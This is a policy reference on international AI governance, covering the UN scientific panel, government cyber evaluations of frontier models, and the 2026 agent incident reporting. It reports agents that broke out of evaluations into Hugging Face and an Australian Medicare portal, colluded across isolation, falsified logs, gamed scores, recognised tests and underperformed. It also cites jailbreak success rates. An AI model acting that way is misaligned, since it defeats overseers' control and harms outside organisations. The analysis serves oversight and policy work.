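An invented example shows why the problem is so stubborn. A government is thinking of restricting a model for a year because it might help gangs attack power grids. The restriction would cost the economy 100 million dollars. If the model really gives that help, a year without the restriction would cause damage of 2 billion on average, and the restriction would prevent all of it. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the help. Restricting is worthwhile if

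*p* × 2,000 million > 100 million, or *p* > 5%.

The arithmetic is easy, but nobody knows *p*. If a review reports that the evidence is limited, the government still can't tell whether *p* is 1% or 20%. A year of research might settle the matter, but the damage would occur during that year.

The government could look for a cheaper measure. Suppose a rule requiring power companies to update their control computers costs 10 million and prevents half the damage. The rule pays off if *p* exceeds 1%, so much weaker evidence would be enough to justify it. This is probably the most useful way out of the dilemma, although it only works where a cheap measure exists.

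Delay does more harm when it rules out a later choice. A government can lift a restriction after a year, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. This favours early action on open-weight models. However, rules tend to stay in force after the reasons for them have gone, and the Panel notes that developers in poorer countries have adapted open models to predict crop yields and read medical images. Statistics do not include the people who would have benefited from a model that a government blocked.

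The Panel grants that governing under uncertainty is normal, but thinks AI is different because capabilities outpace regulation, few companies build the leading systems and some mistakes are irreversible. The last reason is the strongest, since the first two hold for many industries. A review can't remove the dilemma, because it can cover only completed studies. But it can shorten the time between a study and a decision, and show funders which missing study would most narrow the range of *p*.

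### What the military exclusion removes

Under General Assembly resolution 79/325, as the Panel quotes it, the activities of the Panel and of the Global Dialogue "are limited to the non-military domain" and "do not refer to artificial intelligence ...".

The clause excludes autonomous weapons and other military AI, as well as part of a subject that the Panel otherwise covers. The members decided that malicious use of chemical and biological technology falls outside the mandate to the extent that it concerns the military domain. They can therefore ask whether AI would help a terrorist cell grow a pathogen, but not whether it would help an army's weapons programme do the same. The army is more capable because it has laboratories, trained staff and money, so it would face far fewer of the practical obstacles that hold a small group back. A reader who sees only the Panel's discussion of non-state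 actors could get a one-sided view of where the danger lies.

The line is harder to draw for cyberattacks. Military units, civilian intelligence agencies and state-tolerated criminals may all use the same model to break into the same power grid, and investigators often do not know for months which of them did it. The Safety Report has no such clause, and Bengio and colleagues mention state-associated attackers without difficulty.

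The exclusion of military AI makes the Panel's findings least complete on the subjects that most concern the Security Council. In the September brief, the members came close to the limit of their mandate by suggesting that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. They could say so because the agents in question belonged to a company, and they would have had to leave those agents out if an army had been testing them.

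### Who should collect the data, and who should analyse it

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs thinks her four arrangements for dividing the work between the UN and national bodies could be combined. In the Global Observatory article, she suggests that the Panel begin with a global assessment and then add assessments of individual countries, with existing observatories at the OECD and UNESCO doing much of the work. National AI institutes could also evaluate their own countries and report to the Panel.

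The Panel has followed the first part of this advice, except that it collects hardly any of the data it analyses. Its figures on compute, test scores and investment come from research groups such as Epoch AI and Stanford University's AI institute, and some from the developers. Using existing data is quick, but if Epoch AI stopped counting supercomputers, the Panel would lose the number it quotes most prominently.

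A global assessment suits the capabilities of AI models, because a model that can write an attack in Nairobi can write the same one in Oslo. It is much less suited to vulnerability, because whether the attack works depends on how old the control computers are and who maintains them, which varies between countries and even between companies. Country assessments would capture these differences but would cost more.

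Self-reporting on security threats has a drawback besides the uneven quality that Fournier-Tombs mentions. An honest national report on vulnerabilities would help attackers, so a sensible government would leave out the worst ones. The UN could then conclude from the combined reports that the world is safer than it is.

Her remaining option is for the UN to publish data and let each country draw its own conclusions. This could appeal to states that would never accept a joint judgement. But the Panel finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The United States and China would benefit most from the UN's data, even though they need it least.

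Fournier-Tombs argues for country assessments partly on the grounds that a country with little AI adoption has little AI risk. This is true of harms such as those from a faulty hospital system, but not of attacks, since a gang abroad can use AI against a country that has none. The Panel in fact describes the global South as disproportionately exposed because of limited local resilience and reliance on foreign software.

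For now, the most workable combination would be a global review of capabilities and a few country studies for governments that ask for them. This would leave out any country that doesn't want to know what a study would find, or doesn't want others to know.

### The limits of reading what others publish

Reviewers depend on what others choose to test and publish. The Panel's account of the newest cyber capabilities relies heavily on an announcement by Anthropic, which built the model, and an article by Mozilla engineers, who used it. Both may be accurate, but the Panel's members ran no tests themselves, and the Panel complains that even government experts mostly receive the testing data that developers choose to share. Reviewers also see no classified material, so if an intelligence service knew that a group was training people to attack power grids with AI, neither review would include that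 information.

The Panel's 40 busy members had three months, and their haste also led to two slips, neither of which changes a conclusion. The Panel describes the rise in Firefox fixes as a surge of 1,000%, but an increase from 30 to 423 is about 1,300%, and one from 20 to 423 is over 2,000%. It compares American jobs in 2018 with those of 1945 in its summary, but uses 1940 in a later chapter for what appears to be the same finding.

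The most obvious weakness is delay. OpenAI says its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, less than two weeks after the Panel's report appeared. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the breach to between May and July. If some of the agents' activity began in May, the Panel was still drafting its security chapter while a striking example of its subject was under way inside a company. Faster drafting wouldn't have helped, because the members had no way of knowing about it.

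The report still held up fairly well after the attack. The Panel had written that there was growing evidence of agents violating their instructions, and that companies lacked reliable means of control. A government that took those findings seriously on 1 July had no reason to be astonished two weeks later. It would not have known which company to worry about, but a review is not meant to identify one.

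McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, questions the Panel's neutrality. He argues that its questions are political whatever its mandate says, because someone has to decide what counts as a risk or an opportunity, and that its claims to independence need more evidence. The report gives him some support, because the Panel was created by the UN and sees merit in two UN projects. Its members are not supposed to prescribe policy, yet they call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers and governments, and they suggest that a fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help poorer countries. The criticism applies less to the findings on cyberattacks, because Mozilla's bug count would be the same whoever reported it.

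Defenders of the Panel can point to its breadth and its legitimacy. It is hard to think of another text on AI risk that experts from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel have all put their names to, even loosely. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, said that the report put the uneven effects of AI into "a shared scientific language for the first time". According to UN figures that the Panel cites, 118 countries take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Each of them had a vote in the Assembly that created the Panel, whereas they see a report from a British-led secretariat as somebody else's work. Breadth and legitimacy make a government less likely to dismiss a finding unread, though they don't make the finding more accurate.

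The Panel uses thematic briefs to respond faster. It published the first one about ten weeks after the attack, in an unedited version, two days before the Security Council met on loss of control. That is slow for an emergency but very quick for a committee of 40, and it gave diplomats a common account of the incident when they needed it. The brief also separates two kinds of failure, which news reports rarely do, in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. An AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or makes a random mistake, and a more competent system will do so less often. Or it may pursue a goal that conflicts with what its user wants, in which case better planning makes matters worse.

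The Panel gives two readings of what happened at OpenAI. The default reading is that the company overlooked basic cybersecurity, and the brief lists failures in network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and response. The graver reading is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The Panel thinks both lessons apply. Their relative weight matters because stronger isolation would largely deal with the first problem but might only postpone the second. Published research cannot settle how much weight each deserves. That would require changing the training, putting the new agents in the same situation and seeing whether they cheat again, which only the developer or testers with deep access to its models can do.

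## Tests of models by government institutes

A government has to run a model itself to learn more about what it can do than the developer has published. AI security institutes exist mainly to do this. Britain's institute, UK AISI, dates from 2023 and studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Cyberattacks suit this kind of testing better than most threats. Testers can build a network, let a model attack it and then wipe it, but they have no similar way to test whether a fake video would end a peace process.

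### How a capability evaluation works

In a capability evaluation, testers start with a threat and choose tasks to represent it. If the threat is a gang that wants to black out a city, the tasks might be finding a flaw in a program, writing code that exploits it, and moving from one computer to another. Such tasks leave out picking a target and avoiding arrest, which the gang would also have to do.

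Many cyber tasks are capture-the-flag exercises. The testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a deliberate weakness, and the model passes if it retrieves the flag. UK AISI grades its tasks at four levels of difficulty. According to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the easiest tasks are within reach of someone with technical skills but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, and the hardest are at the level of someone with ten or more years in the field.

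A model on its own only produces text, so testers connect it to a program called a scaffold, which runs the commands the model writes and shows it the results. They also limit how many tokens (words or fragments of words) the model may read and write in one attempt. Both the scaffold and the limit affect the score. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that raising the limit changes how capable a model looks and even how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving. To measure the most a model can do, testers also need a version without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests.

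A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so testers repeat each task several times. They score the attempts by checking whether the model found the flag or by counting how many steps of a longer attack it completed. Then they compare the result with an earlier model, the time a human expert would need, or a threshold. France's institute advises evaluators to decide first whom a test is for and which results would change the next step, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This advice is especially useful for governments that disagree, because they will find it easier to agree on a threshold before they know whether a model exceeds it.

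### A simulated attack in 32 steps

UK AISI's best-known test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to one part of the network and tries to take over all of it. The attack has 32 steps and passes through about 20 computers in four separate sections. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens.

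UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes computers that run industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls.

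Both simulated networks are easier to attack than a well-run real one because they have no defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given access to them. The institute could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

A month later, the result was out of date. UK AISI had received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a later saved version of the same model. Its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. A shared assessment that says only "Claude Mythos Preview" would therefore not make clear which of two quite different results it relies on.

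### What ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts do not establish that a model succeeds 30% of the time, any more than three heads in ten tosses establish that a coin is bent. Statisticians express the doubt as a 95% interval, a range they calculate by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples. With success rate *p*, number of attempts *n* and the constant *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

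(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 successes in 10, this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10 it gives about 31% to 83%, so the two ranges overlap a good deal. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes in about 37% of such comparisons, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. The scores on The Last Ones therefore do not prove that the newer version is better, though it probably is, because it also finished Cooling Tower.

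Suppose two governments agree to restrict any model that can complete the attack at least half the time, but disagree about the burden of proof. The cautious government restricts a model unless the whole uncertainty interval for its success rate lies below 50%, while the sceptical one restricts it only if the whole interval lies above 50%. If the model succeeds in 3 or 6 of ten attempts, only the cautious government restricts it. The two agree only if it succeeds at most once or at least nine times.

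More attempts would narrow the interval, to about 22% to 40% if a model succeeded 30 times in 100, and neither government would dispute the result. UK AISI puts the cost of one attempt with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so a hundred attempts would cost about $8,500, which is very little for settling a dispute between states.

However, the interval accounts only for chance, and the governments might disagree about much more. The cautious government could point out that attackers can try again. Even at an 11% success rate, a gang has about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The sceptical government could reply that in a guarded network the first failed attempt would set off an alarm, which would prevent a second. Both would be right about some networks. In the blackout example from the start of this reference, analysts put the chance that the gang's attack works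 at 50%, and no number of runs against an undefended simulation could confirm that figure for a particular power company.

### How fast the capability is growing

To track trends, UK AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. For example, UK AISI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Testers timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

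In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, which raises growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and UK AISI says it is unclear whether their results are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

The direction of the trend is well supported. The estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5 months if any single model from the period before Mythos Preview is left out. UK AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research organisation that measures a broader set of software skills.

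The level of the time horizon is much less certain, because the test is now almost too easy for the models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens a task, a fortieth of the budget for the network simulations, because without the cap success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The figure of 16 minutes was measured under this deliberate limit, so it should not reassure ministers about what the model can do with more tokens.

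By the autumn, UK AISI was also reporting on what models do without being told to. In September it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the target will later install. A time horizon can't capture unsanctioned behavior, because it measures how well a model does what it is told.

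### The institutes' joint exercises

Nine countries and the European Union compare their methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The United Kingdom became coordinator at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, after which the members dropped "safety" from the name, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

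The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has held three joint testing exercises, which were mainly rehearsals. In the first, in November 2024, members tested one model on two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company of that name). They recorded their settings, such as limits on answer length, so that they could discuss how differences in method affected the results. The network presented its findings about the process and deliberately gave less attention to the model's performance.

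Differences in test settings alone can cause a dispute. Suppose two institutes put the same 100 questions to the same model, which reasons at length before it answers. One institute's software cuts off each reply after 500 words and marks 20 unfinished replies wrong, so the institute reports a score of 60%. The other sets no limit and reports 80%. Allies would find the cause in an afternoon if both had kept records, but rivals might accuse each other of cheating.

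CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, notes that models tend to score lower on a popular programming test when it runs the test than when other evaluators do. It thinks this is probably due to differences in instructions, scaffolds and token budgets.

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, in February 2025. It tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). This matters for security because attackers can get around a safeguard that works in English but fails in Swahili by writing in Swahili. Kenya's testers may also know more about this subject than Britain's.

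In July 2025 the network turned to AI agents, testing them for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) explains. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States is missing from the published participant lists for both the language and agent exercises, although most leading developers are American.

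The network completed its first guide to good practice at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guide covers how to define a test's purpose, keep results comparable, get the best performance out of a model, and log and check the runs. Common methods make a result harder to dismiss, though governments may still disagree about what it implies.

### Testing a rival's models

A state can test a rival's open-weight models without permission. The leading Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so the United States and Britain can download and examine them. The most capable American models are mostly closed, and outsiders can use them only through interfaces the developer controls. A Chinese institute could test those models as a customer, with the safeguards switched on, but could not learn as much about them.

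The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 tests. The DeepSeek models performed worse on almost all of them. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions that attackers had planted to divert them from their task.

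In the same announcement, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report showed clearly that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Readers in China could reasonably question whether the agency would have published the opposite result, since the minister who oversees it wants to sell American AI.

CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, partly addresses this. The testers committed to a set of tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that they were running the model properly. They also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven tests, a finding that does not help sell American models.

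To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θ*i*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*j*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*i* − δ*j*))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. So if V4 Pro solves a task one time in four (odds of 1 to 3), the method predicts that Opus 4.6 solves it about half the time and GPT-5.5 about four times in five.

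A single score makes it easy to express a gap between models in months, but it can hide important differences in particular skills. CAISI gives equal weight to five subjects, so cyber skills make up only a fifth of the score. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on one mathematics contest, by 97% to 92%, but trailed it on cyber tasks, by 32% to 46%. The cyber result is more relevant to a government worried about power grids.

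Estimates of how far V4 Pro trails the best American models depend on who measured and what they tested:

| Who measured | What they tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Tests it selected for its own report | About 2 months |
| UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine tests in five subjects | About 8 months |

All of these could be right. A model can do well on single tasks and still fail in a long attack, and developers tend to favor tests on which their own models do well. A determined attacker would work to get the best performance out of an open-weight model. UK AISI's testers made no special effort to do so, and the institute says its method therefore probably underestimates these models slightly.

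In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two had by then finished it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. One success in ten gives a Wilson interval of about 2% to 40%, so the size of Kimi K3's gap to the leaders is uncertain when judged by completion rate alone.

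A second test in the same assessment gave a clearer result. The model had to write a working attack for each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

China's state media gave a more favorable assessment. Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) cited a report by the news agency Xinhua, which said evaluations had shown that Kimi K3's overall level was close to that of the world's leading closed models. Both statements could be true, since one is about general ability and the other about cyberattacks. But if each government relied on its own statement, the two would start a negotiation with very different ideas of how much time they have.

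Lower ability also doesn't make a model safer. The testers had the American models' safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot later released the model's trained parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so no one can now withdraw it. A small gang may find a weaker model without restrictions more useful than a stronger one that refuses its requests.

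The Chinese objections on record from July 2026 mainly concern the American charge that Chinese companies distilled American models, meaning that they trained their own models on the American models' outputs. *China respinge posibilele sancțiuni americane împotriva companiilor de IA*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Curierul Național, quotes China's commerce ministry as opposing the politicisation of scientific and technical questions. China could easily extend that complaint to the tests, especially if Washington used them to justify sanctions or a ban.

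American politicians have raised the opposite objection. In a November 2026 report, committee chairmen argue that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). This is possible, and a hidden weakness would be hard to find, but no test result could count against the claim unless its supporters specify what testers should look for. The chairmen also recommend building an American alternative to the Chinese models, and this will not convince the Chinese government that their interest is purely technical.

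### Why a test result can mislead

The Panel's report describes evaluation methods as underdeveloped and the institutions that could provide independent assessments as being at an early stage. A developer chooses which data to share, which version of a model to hand over, and when to do so. UK AISI could correct its April result only because it received a newer checkpoint. Without that checkpoint, the April figures would have looked just as authoritative. The obvious remedy is earlier and deeper access, which the companies would have to grant.

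A model may also have seen a public test during training, in which case its score shows little about its ability. CAISI therefore keeps some tests private. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a new set of 600 chemistry questions that an American company developed with the centre and whose data it withholds from model developers. However, a rival government cannot check a private test. A Chinese institute could repeat the Chrome test, which is public, but not the private ones. Canada's institute suggests that evaluators publish their aims and methods and withhold only the dangerous details and the test questions. Two rival states could go further and each contribute secret questions to a test that both run.

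Tests also stop distinguishing between the best models once they become too easy. UK AISI expects this to happen soon with networks that have no defences, and is building simulations with active defenders. Adding defenders should also reduce the dispute over whether the results apply to real networks. Testers could keep the results comparable with those of 2026 by running the old simulation alongside the new one for a while.

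Sometimes a model passes a test without having the skill being tested. It might find the flag in a file that the testers left accessible instead of breaking into the system. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators can catch this by reading what the model did as well as checking the final score. This takes far longer, and UK AISI has released software to help. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gives the example of an agent that books the correct flight but makes a huge mistake along the way. A tester who checks only the booking would miss the mistake.

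Test results can be misleading if a model recognises that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. The Panel warns that leading systems are increasingly able to do this and to produce misleading results that favour their own continued operation. A model that behaves well because it has recognised the test may behave worse in ordinary use, and one that deliberately underperforms will look less capable than it is. In one UK AISI experiment, an agent in a closed test environment worked out the name of the organisation running it. UK AISI has compared ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance, and researchers can also make tests look more like everyday work, but neither approach gives a government certainty.

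For a shared assessment, this means that a model's success on a test is more informative than its failure. If a model completes a 32-step attack and the testers have ruled out cheating, they know it can carry out that attack, whatever it believed about its situation. If it fails, it may lack the skill, the budget may have been too small, or it may not have shown what it can do. Tests are therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, which helps a government that wants to restrict models more than one that wants to release them.

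Testers of agents have to examine more than the model. Singapore's institute recommends testing the whole system, including its tools and the environment it works in. The Panel adds that interactions between agents may create new risks, which a test of one agent would miss. Testing agents can also be dangerous. UK AISI has disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and has since changed its security.

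### Who can test, and by what right

Any government with enough chips and engineers can test an open-weight model, though most lack the expertise. To test a closed model before its release or without its safeguards, a government also needs the developer's cooperation.

Britain has that cooperation but no power to compel it. UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The arrangement has produced results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents on recent models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by its American counterpart. It adds that UK AISI's chief technology officer advises the prime minister and that its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. These links help UK AISI get the British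 government's attention, but a Russian or Chinese diplomat would cite them as a reason not to trust its findings.

The American centre is in the same country as the developers but has less influence over them. Neither companies nor other parts of the government are legally required to heed it. According to Transformer, the centre appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the Commerce Department blocked them, but its evaluation seems to have had little effect on the decision. In May 2026 the department removed, without explanation, a web page about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year. UK AISI's budget is almost six times as large according to Transformer, and about eight times according to Associated Press.

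In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The joint assessment of Kimi K3 still came out in July. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader, and had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. However good the tests are, their results cannot serve as a common basis for other governments if the United States does not share them.

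The European Union has a firmer legal basis for testing, since Article 92 of its AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it. But the Commission still needs engineers who can do the testing, and a company could avoid evaluation by keeping its newest model out of the European market. Kenya, the network's only African member, has no frontier developer of its own and too small a market to bargain with, so for closed models it depends largely on what Britain and the United States decide to share.

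## Incident reports and alert channels between governments

An incident report describes what an AI system did to people who never agreed to a test. A sceptical government therefore can't object that the network was artificial or had no defenders, as it can when testers choose the conditions. Several incident reports came out in the summer of 2026, and in September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of new incidents.

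### What a case report can establish

One well-documented incident is enough to prove that such incidents can happen. With good records, investigators can also work out what task the agent had, how it left its test environment, which safeguards failed and who noticed. Other developers can then fix the same weaknesses in their own systems. The details also help a government judge whether an intrusion was an accident or an attack.

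A case report can't show how often such incidents happen. To estimate that, a government would also need to know how many incidents went unreported and how many AI agents did similar work without causing trouble.

Comparing two separate searches would give a rough estimate of how many cases go unreported. Suppose developers find 20 intrusions in their own records, the owners of the affected systems find 15 in theirs, and five cases are on both lists. The owners then caught a quarter of the developers' 20. If they caught a quarter of all intrusions, the total is 15 ÷ ¼ = 60. The two lists contain 30 different cases, so another 30 were missed by both sides. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. It assumes that the searches are independent, but clumsy intrusions are easier for both sides to notice, so the true total would probably be above 60. Governments can't yet make this estimate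 for AI agents because neither developers nor owners report systematically.

### The agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during an evaluation of their cyber skills. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out.

OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR, the research organisation that measures time horizons, published a brief independent investigation. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Their motive matters to a government deciding whether an incident was sabotage, though it would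 matter less to a company whose systems the agents had entered.

The agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, which cited Reuters. Logs are the main evidence in almost any such report, so an investigator needs copies that the agents could not have altered. A rival government would also want to know who kept the copies.

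Anthropic searched its own records and disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest case dated from April, at least three months before the disclosure. The company added a fourth case in September. OpenAI disclosed within about five days that an agent in a training run had got past internet restrictions on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot.

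The best-known cases all come from American companies. Their agents may be more capable than others, or the companies may search harder and publish more. A government that ranked developers by the number of incidents they disclosed could punish the most candid one.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the event. OpenAI said the intrusion happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that it had no evidence of access to individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

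The harm seems to have been small, but the dates are useful because they show how the delay was divided between discovering the intrusion and warning about it. If OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 1 August, discovery took 44 days and the warning another 40. If it did so on 31 August, discovery took 74 days and the warning another 10. More than half of the delay therefore came before anyone at the company knew of the intrusion.

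A reporting deadline would have shortened only the later step, because such deadlines normally start when a company becomes aware of an incident. With a 72-hour limit, Australia would have heard about the intrusion 47 to 77 days after it happened. A rule to shorten discovery would have to require developers to record what their agents do outside the test environment and to review those records promptly. A weekly review would have revealed the intrusion by 25 June at the latest, if the reviewers had recognised it. A weekly review and a 72-hour limit together would have cut the 84-day delay to about 10 days.

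Reviewing millions of agent runs every week would be expensive, and software would have to do most of it. Developers could start with the much smaller task of checking for outside traffic from agents that are supposed to stay inside a closed environment. These agents should produce none, so any that appears is worth examining.

The owner of the portal could also have raised the alarm. Australian officials apparently did not notice the agent or did not know whose it was. If developers had to label their agents' traffic with the company's name and an emergency contact, a website's operator could call the developer within the hour. The developer's network would have to add the label, because an agent that falsifies logs might also remove its own label.

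A reporting rule also has to specify whom the company must tell. If OpenAI had been required to inform only Washington, Canberra would have depended on a US official with other priorities to pass on the warning. For an intrusion into a foreign ministry's website, the simplest rule is that the company informs the ministry directly and the company's own government at the same time.

### The reporting systems that exist

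The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its software scans news reports and sorts them into incidents, in which an AI system contributed to harm, and hazards, which could plausibly have led to harm. In 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, so that countries could describe cases in the same way. The monitor is cheap and open to everyone, but it counts only what journalists write about, so it could not record the Australian case while only OpenAI knew of it. A rise in entries may also mean only that editors have become more interested in AI.

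Legal reporting duties can reveal incidents that the press doesn't know about. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines for these reports. California has had a reporting law since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. China's rules on network security incidents set the shortest deadlines, but they apply to network operators, who are more often the victims of an AI agent than its developers.

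| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Would it have covered the Medicare case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Doubtful, since the harm was outside the EU |
| California | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Doubtful, since nobody was hurt |
| New York, from 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Not yet in force |
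| China | Network operators | 1 to 4 hours for serious incidents | No, since the operator was Australian |

California's definition can leave out serious warning signs. It covers loss of control of a model if this causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that enters a statistics portal without authorisation and reads some files may meet neither condition. Lawmakers had good reason to set a high threshold, because an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook an important one. But the 2026 cases suggest that unauthorised entry into somebody else's system should be reportable even when it does no damage.

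None of these rules clearly requires a company in California to warn an Australian ministry, let alone a Chinese one. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that the United States and China would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. Only then could the two governments agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

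### How the US–China channel came about

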